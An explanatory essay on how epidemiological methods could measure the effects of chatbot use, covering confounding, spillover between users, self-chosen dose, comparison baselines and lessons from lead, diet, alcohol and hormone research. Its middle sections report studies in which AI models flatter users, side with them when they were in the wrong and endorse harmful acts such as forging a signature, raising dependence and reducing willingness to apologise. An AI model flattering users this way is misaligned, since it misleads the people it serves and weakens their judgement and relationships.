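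Tailoring can make two sound trials give different results. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, describes two imaginary trials of an operation with identical protocols and similar patients. In one, experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, hospitals ignore risk when they assign surgeons, and many patients die. A chatbot may similarly match its responses to its users. If it is careful with people who mention depression and flatters people who argue back, its average effect will depend on how many of each a trial recruits.

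The best solution is to randomise the system's tendencies and let its replies vary. Doctors test adaptive treatments this way, comparing rules such as "double the dose if the patient has not improved in four weeks". Kirk and colleagues did the same when they made a chatbot warmer or colder. This method is good enough for deciding which system to release, but finding out which replies caused harm is harder, because each person received different replies and helped to produce them.

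Epidemiologists disagree about how precisely they need to define a treatment. For exercise, *Causal Inference* recommends specifying the type, duration, frequency and intensity, but not whether people run clockwise around the park. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that a strict rule would stop researchers from calling obesity a cause of death, since exercise and liposuction both reduce weight but may affect mortality differently. Dependence on AI is similar, because ways of reducing it, such as blocking a chatbot or training it to give hints instead of answers, may also have different effects. A cohort study that found worse outcomes among dependent people would be a useful warning even if nobody had specified how to reduce their dependence, but it could not show which method to choose.

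### Friends who use AI, and the last non-users

Most causal estimates assume that one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome. Parikh and colleagues argue that this assumption can fail with AI, because an algorithm may learn from one person's behaviour and change what her friends see.

Friends can also affect one another directly. In the following example, using a chatbot makes a pupil one point less lonely, but also leaves her with less time for her schoolmates:

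change in loneliness = −1 (if she uses a chatbot) + 2 × share of schoolmates who use one

| Share of the school using chatbots | Change for users | Change for non-users |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| Half | 0 | +1 |
| All | +1 | – |

Suppose that in a school where half the pupils use chatbots, users score one point lower for loneliness than non-users, but that pupils in a school where everyone uses chatbots score one point higher than pupils in a school where nobody does. A well-run randomised trial inside the first school would show a benefit and miss the harm that pupils' use does to one another. Each pupil gains by using a chatbot whatever the others do, so nobody has a reason to stop. One pupil's use could also help others, for instance if a girl learns from a chatbot that her friend's rash needs a doctor.

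Researchers can separate the two effects by randomising twice, first setting the share of pupils in each school who will use AI and then choosing which pupils those are. Vaccine researchers use similar designs, because vaccinating one person can protect another. This design should be enough for schools and offices, if the trial includes many of them. It would miss an effect that spreads through the job market or the whole internet, because that effect would reach every school in the trial.

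Universal AI use creates a separate problem, because researchers have nobody to compare if everyone in a study has the same exposure. Researchers studying lead had almost no unexposed children, but they could compare children who had far more lead in their blood with those who had less. Comparisons between heavy and light AI users will likewise remain possible. But researchers will no longer be able to tell whether light use is better or worse than none, because the few remaining non-users will be unusual people.

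Studies in which people stop using AI can only partly replace measurements taken before they started, because stopping does not necessarily reverse the effects of starting. Comparing today's teenagers with those of 2015 would mix the effects of AI with those of everything else that has changed since. It would be better to measure loneliness, attention and skills in people who have not yet started using AI, while there are still enough of them to study.

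### Users who set their own dose

Unlike children who breathed lead, people who use AI decide how much to use it, and they adjust the amount to how they feel. In a cohort study, weighting can partly correct for this.

How much people want to use AI may also depend on the kind of AI they get. A flattering chatbot may increase its users' exposure by making them want to keep talking to it, whereas a polluted street does not make people want to breathe more deeply. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, which were unlabelled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say that the sycophantic chatbot had understood them best, but not more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

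A flattering chatbot may lead people to use it more, and a trial that assigns everyone the same number of conversations misses the harm from that extra use. Suppose each flattering conversation adds 0.01 points to a person's loneliness score. A trial that fixes the number at 20 would find an increase of 0.2, but if people would choose to have 30, the total effect is 0.3. Researchers can measure the total effect by randomly assigning which chatbot people get and letting them decide how much to use it. A second trial with fixed amounts would show how much of the effect comes from extra use.

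This is a very good way to measure the effect of offering someone a system, but it does not provide a dose-response curve, since people still choose their own dose. Comparing heavy users with light ones could even make AI look safer than it is. If people cut back when a chatbot upsets them, the heaviest users will tend to be those it harms least.

### Compared to what?

Nobody has to ask what lead in the blood replaces, but an hour with a chatbot replaces something, perhaps a phone call or a video. This matters for the best-known experiments on flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 11,587 prompts of three kinds:

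- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than humans did.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

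They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those with the critical one, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger. People also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more inclined to use the AI again.

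Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, accepts that the experiments compare the effects of more and less flattery. He objects that they don't measure harm relative to what people would otherwise do about a quarrel, such as complain to a spouse. In one experiment, researchers instructed the critical chatbot to see the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most spouses would be. The humans in the first study were strangers on the internet and advice columnists, who may flatter less than friends do.

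The percentages Cheng and colleagues report imply average ratings of about 4.2 after the critical chatbot and 5.2 after the flattering one. The other two ratings in the table are invented.

| What the person would otherwise have done | How right she would feel | Effect of the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to the critical chatbot | 4.2 | +1.0 |
| Talk to a sympathetic friend | 4.8 | +0.4 |
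| Brood alone | 5.4 | −0.2 |

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a similar point in a letter to *Science*: "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They chose people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online judges. They write that it "remains an open question" whether friends and family would differ more or less from AI.

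The reply defends the comparison between models and strangers well. Someone who thinks a verdict is impartial has reason to care whether an impartial person would agree with it, and in one of the experiments flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. But the reply does not refute Tappin's main point. The experiments show that a less flattering chatbot would be better at making people reconsider, but not that people are worse off for having chatbots.

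The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did have one, and still found that people who got flattery were less satisfied with their social lives. It also had a group that carried on as usual without AI, which is close to the comparison Tappin wants. The trial paper's main text does not compare that group's outcomes with those of the other groups. The team has published its data, so someone could make that comparison for intellectual humility and for how well people felt others understood them.

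The choice of comparison affects findings of benefit just as much. Tappin describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. He also describes a trial in which Therabot, a therapy chatbot, improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks. The comparison group was on a waiting list, which may itself make people feel worse. Drug companies usually test a new drug against the existing treatment, but nobody knows what the equivalent comparison is for an evening with a chatbot.

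*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) examined the browsing of 45,386 households and suggests that ChatGPT may replace web searches in some households and prompt more of them in others. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) finds AI and search side by side in many browsing sessions, but warns that browsing records cannot show what people would have done without AI. These records also leave out everything offline, including the questions that Zhao and colleagues think people would otherwise have asked each other.

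Even with good records, the overall effect would be a weighted average:

effect on the population = Σ (share of use that replaces an activity × effect compared with that activity)

Suppose chatbot use lowers loneliness by 0.10 SD when it replaces watching videos, raises it by 0.20 SD when it replaces time with friends, and otherwise makes no difference. If half of use replaces videos and 30% replaces time with friends, the net effect is −0.05 + 0.06, a rise of 0.01 SD. If 60% replaces videos and 20% replaces time with friends, the same chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.02 SD.

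Randomising access to a chatbot gives the right comparison without researchers having to list the alternatives. They offer a chatbot to half the participants, and the others do whatever they would have done anyway. This works well for the people in the trial, but the results may not apply to people with other alternatives, or to the same people later. Tappin notes that once everyone uses chatbots, a friend whom someone would have called may be busy using one.

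Regulators also face the difficulty of choosing a baseline for comparison. The EU's ban on manipulative AI covers systems that lead people to a decision "they would not have otherwise taken". According to Tappin, neither the AI Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means no AI, a less manipulative AI or another source of advice.

### Nothing like a blood test

No measurement of a person's body can show how much flattery she has received from an AI, whereas Needleman could measure lead in a child's teeth years after the child had absorbed it. Chat logs can partly replace such a measurement, and they are better in one way because they contain dates and content. But they show what appeared on the screen, not what the reader took in or how much it still influences her.

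Researchers therefore have to infer persistence from the outcome, and a single measurement is not enough. Suppose a user has one harmful event a month and is about 12 points lonelier after a year. Each event may have added one point that never fades, or it may have added three points, with a quarter of what remains fading each month, which would leave the user 11.6 points lonelier. Researchers could not distinguish the two cases with a survey at the end of the year. If the events then stopped, they could do so with a second survey three months later, when the user would be 12 points lonelier in the first case and 4.9 in the second.

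Researchers can address this problem by continuing to measure people after their exposure falls, ideally after they or a company have reduced it. This works for harm that fades over weeks or months. If harm lasts for many years, the follow-up has to last as long, and people will use other AI systems in the meantime.

### Is an unneeded skill a loss?

Hardly anyone would argue that a child is better off with a lower IQ, but people disagree about whether it matters if an adult can no longer read a map.

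One answer is to ask what happens when the tool is missing. In the Polish study, the measured fall in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas was 6 percentage points. If that fall were real, and AI raised detection by 5 points whenever it was on, the gain would outweigh the loss for patients on average as long as doctors used it in more than about 55% of examinations. The calculation leaves out whether doctors can still notice the system's mistakes, and who will train their successors. It also leaves out people who value a skill for its own sake, such as someone who wants to write her own letters even though a machine writes good ones.

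The outcomes in the flattery experiments are also debatable. Cheng and colleagues treat less willingness to apologise as harm, which is reasonable for the imagined disputes, where outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. The harm is less clear in the real conflicts, because nobody had heard the other side and some participants may already have been apologising too much.

Users disagree about whether agreeable replies are harmful. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) describes interviews and comments from LGBTQ+ people about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. One participant complained that AI "only tells you what you want to hear" and might leave harmful behaviour unquestioned. Others valued its agreeableness, often because they had no comparable support from people. A researcher who scored every agreeable reply as harmful would overrule these users, though some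 of them might be mistaken about what is good for them.

No statistical method can settle which changes count as harm, and a single total of "AI harm" would hide the disagreement in the weights given to each outcome. Researchers can instead report each outcome separately, state in advance which direction they consider worse and why, and ask participants at the start which skills they want to keep. Readers with different values could then use the same results.

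### Diet, alcohol, medicines and social media

Epidemiologists have studied other exposures that resemble AI more closely than lead does.

| Feature of AI | Diet | Alcohol | Medicines | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes under the same name | Sometimes, as recipes change | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Adapts to each person | No | No | Doctors adjust the dose | Yes |
| Affects people who don't use it | Slightly | Yes, through drink-driving for example | Sometimes, as with vaccines | Yes |
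| People set their own dose | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Can do good | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Has a physical test for exposure | For some nutrients | For recent drinking | Often | No |

The most useful approach is that of diet researchers, who estimate the effect of replacing one food with another, such as butter with olive oil, because a person who eats less of one food usually eats more of something else. A day has a fixed number of hours, so researchers could similarly estimate the effect of replacing an hour with friends, or an hour of television, with an hour of AI use.

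Research on diet also shows that observational findings can mislead. In the 1980s, observational studies found less lung cancer among people who ate more foods rich in beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots and leafy vegetables, and among people with more of it in their blood. In 1994, a Finnish trial that gave 29,133 male smokers beta-carotene pills or a placebo reported 18% more lung cancer in the beta-carotene group. An American trial of 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers stopped early in 1996 after finding 28% more.

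People who eat many vegetables probably differ from others in ways that statistical adjustment did not remove. The beta-carotene pills also supplied far more of the nutrient than food does, without the other substances in vegetables. Measuring beta-carotene in the blood made the exposure data more accurate but did not remove the confounding. Likewise, researchers with perfect chat logs might confirm that students who look things up with AI are less depressed, but persuading other students to do the same might still not reduce their depression.

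Alcohol research shows how a comparison group can create a false benefit. For years, moderate drinkers appeared healthier than non-drinkers, partly because some of the non-drinkers had quit due to illness. Later studies in China compared men whose genes make drinking more or less pleasant. Stroke risk rose steadily with the amount of drinking those genes predicted, and moderate drinking gave no protection. If moderate AI users turn out to be happier than non-users, researchers should first check how many of the non-users are former users and why they stopped.

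Medicines have a fixed formula, trials before sale and a known alternative for comparison. AI currently has none of these. Research on medicines also shows how badly studies of established users can go wrong. Such studies suggested that hormone therapy protected postmenopausal women from heart disease, but in 2002 an American trial of 16,608 women found more heart disease among those taking oestrogen and progestin. The earlier studies had included many long-term users, so they often missed women who had heart attacks soon after starting therapy. When researchers later reanalysed observational data by following each woman from the date she started therapy, the results disagreed much less with the trial.

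Social media is the closest match to AI use, but it has the least satisfactory research record. Researchers spent years analysing people's rough estimates of their own screen time while companies held the usage logs, and they still dispute both the size of the association with harm and its cause. Research on AI use could easily run into the same problems.

### What carries over

Much of the method still applies despite these differences. Researchers can distinguish ambient from personal exposure, record exposure before outcomes, correct for measurement error, and calculate how a small average change would affect a large population. They can draw a dose-response curve for one clearly defined property of a chatbot, among one group of people, over a period when the model did not change. They can also look for groups that react unusually strongly, as researchers studying lead did with young children.

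AI use has no common unit of exposure, as micrograms are for pollutants and drugs, so researchers cannot simply add up exposure to a tutor, a companion and a news feed. Without a common unit, they cannot set a general safe limit, and a dose-response curve from 2026 may be wrong for the models of 2028. Researchers also cannot treat zero as the safest dose, because for some people the alternative to a chatbot is worse.
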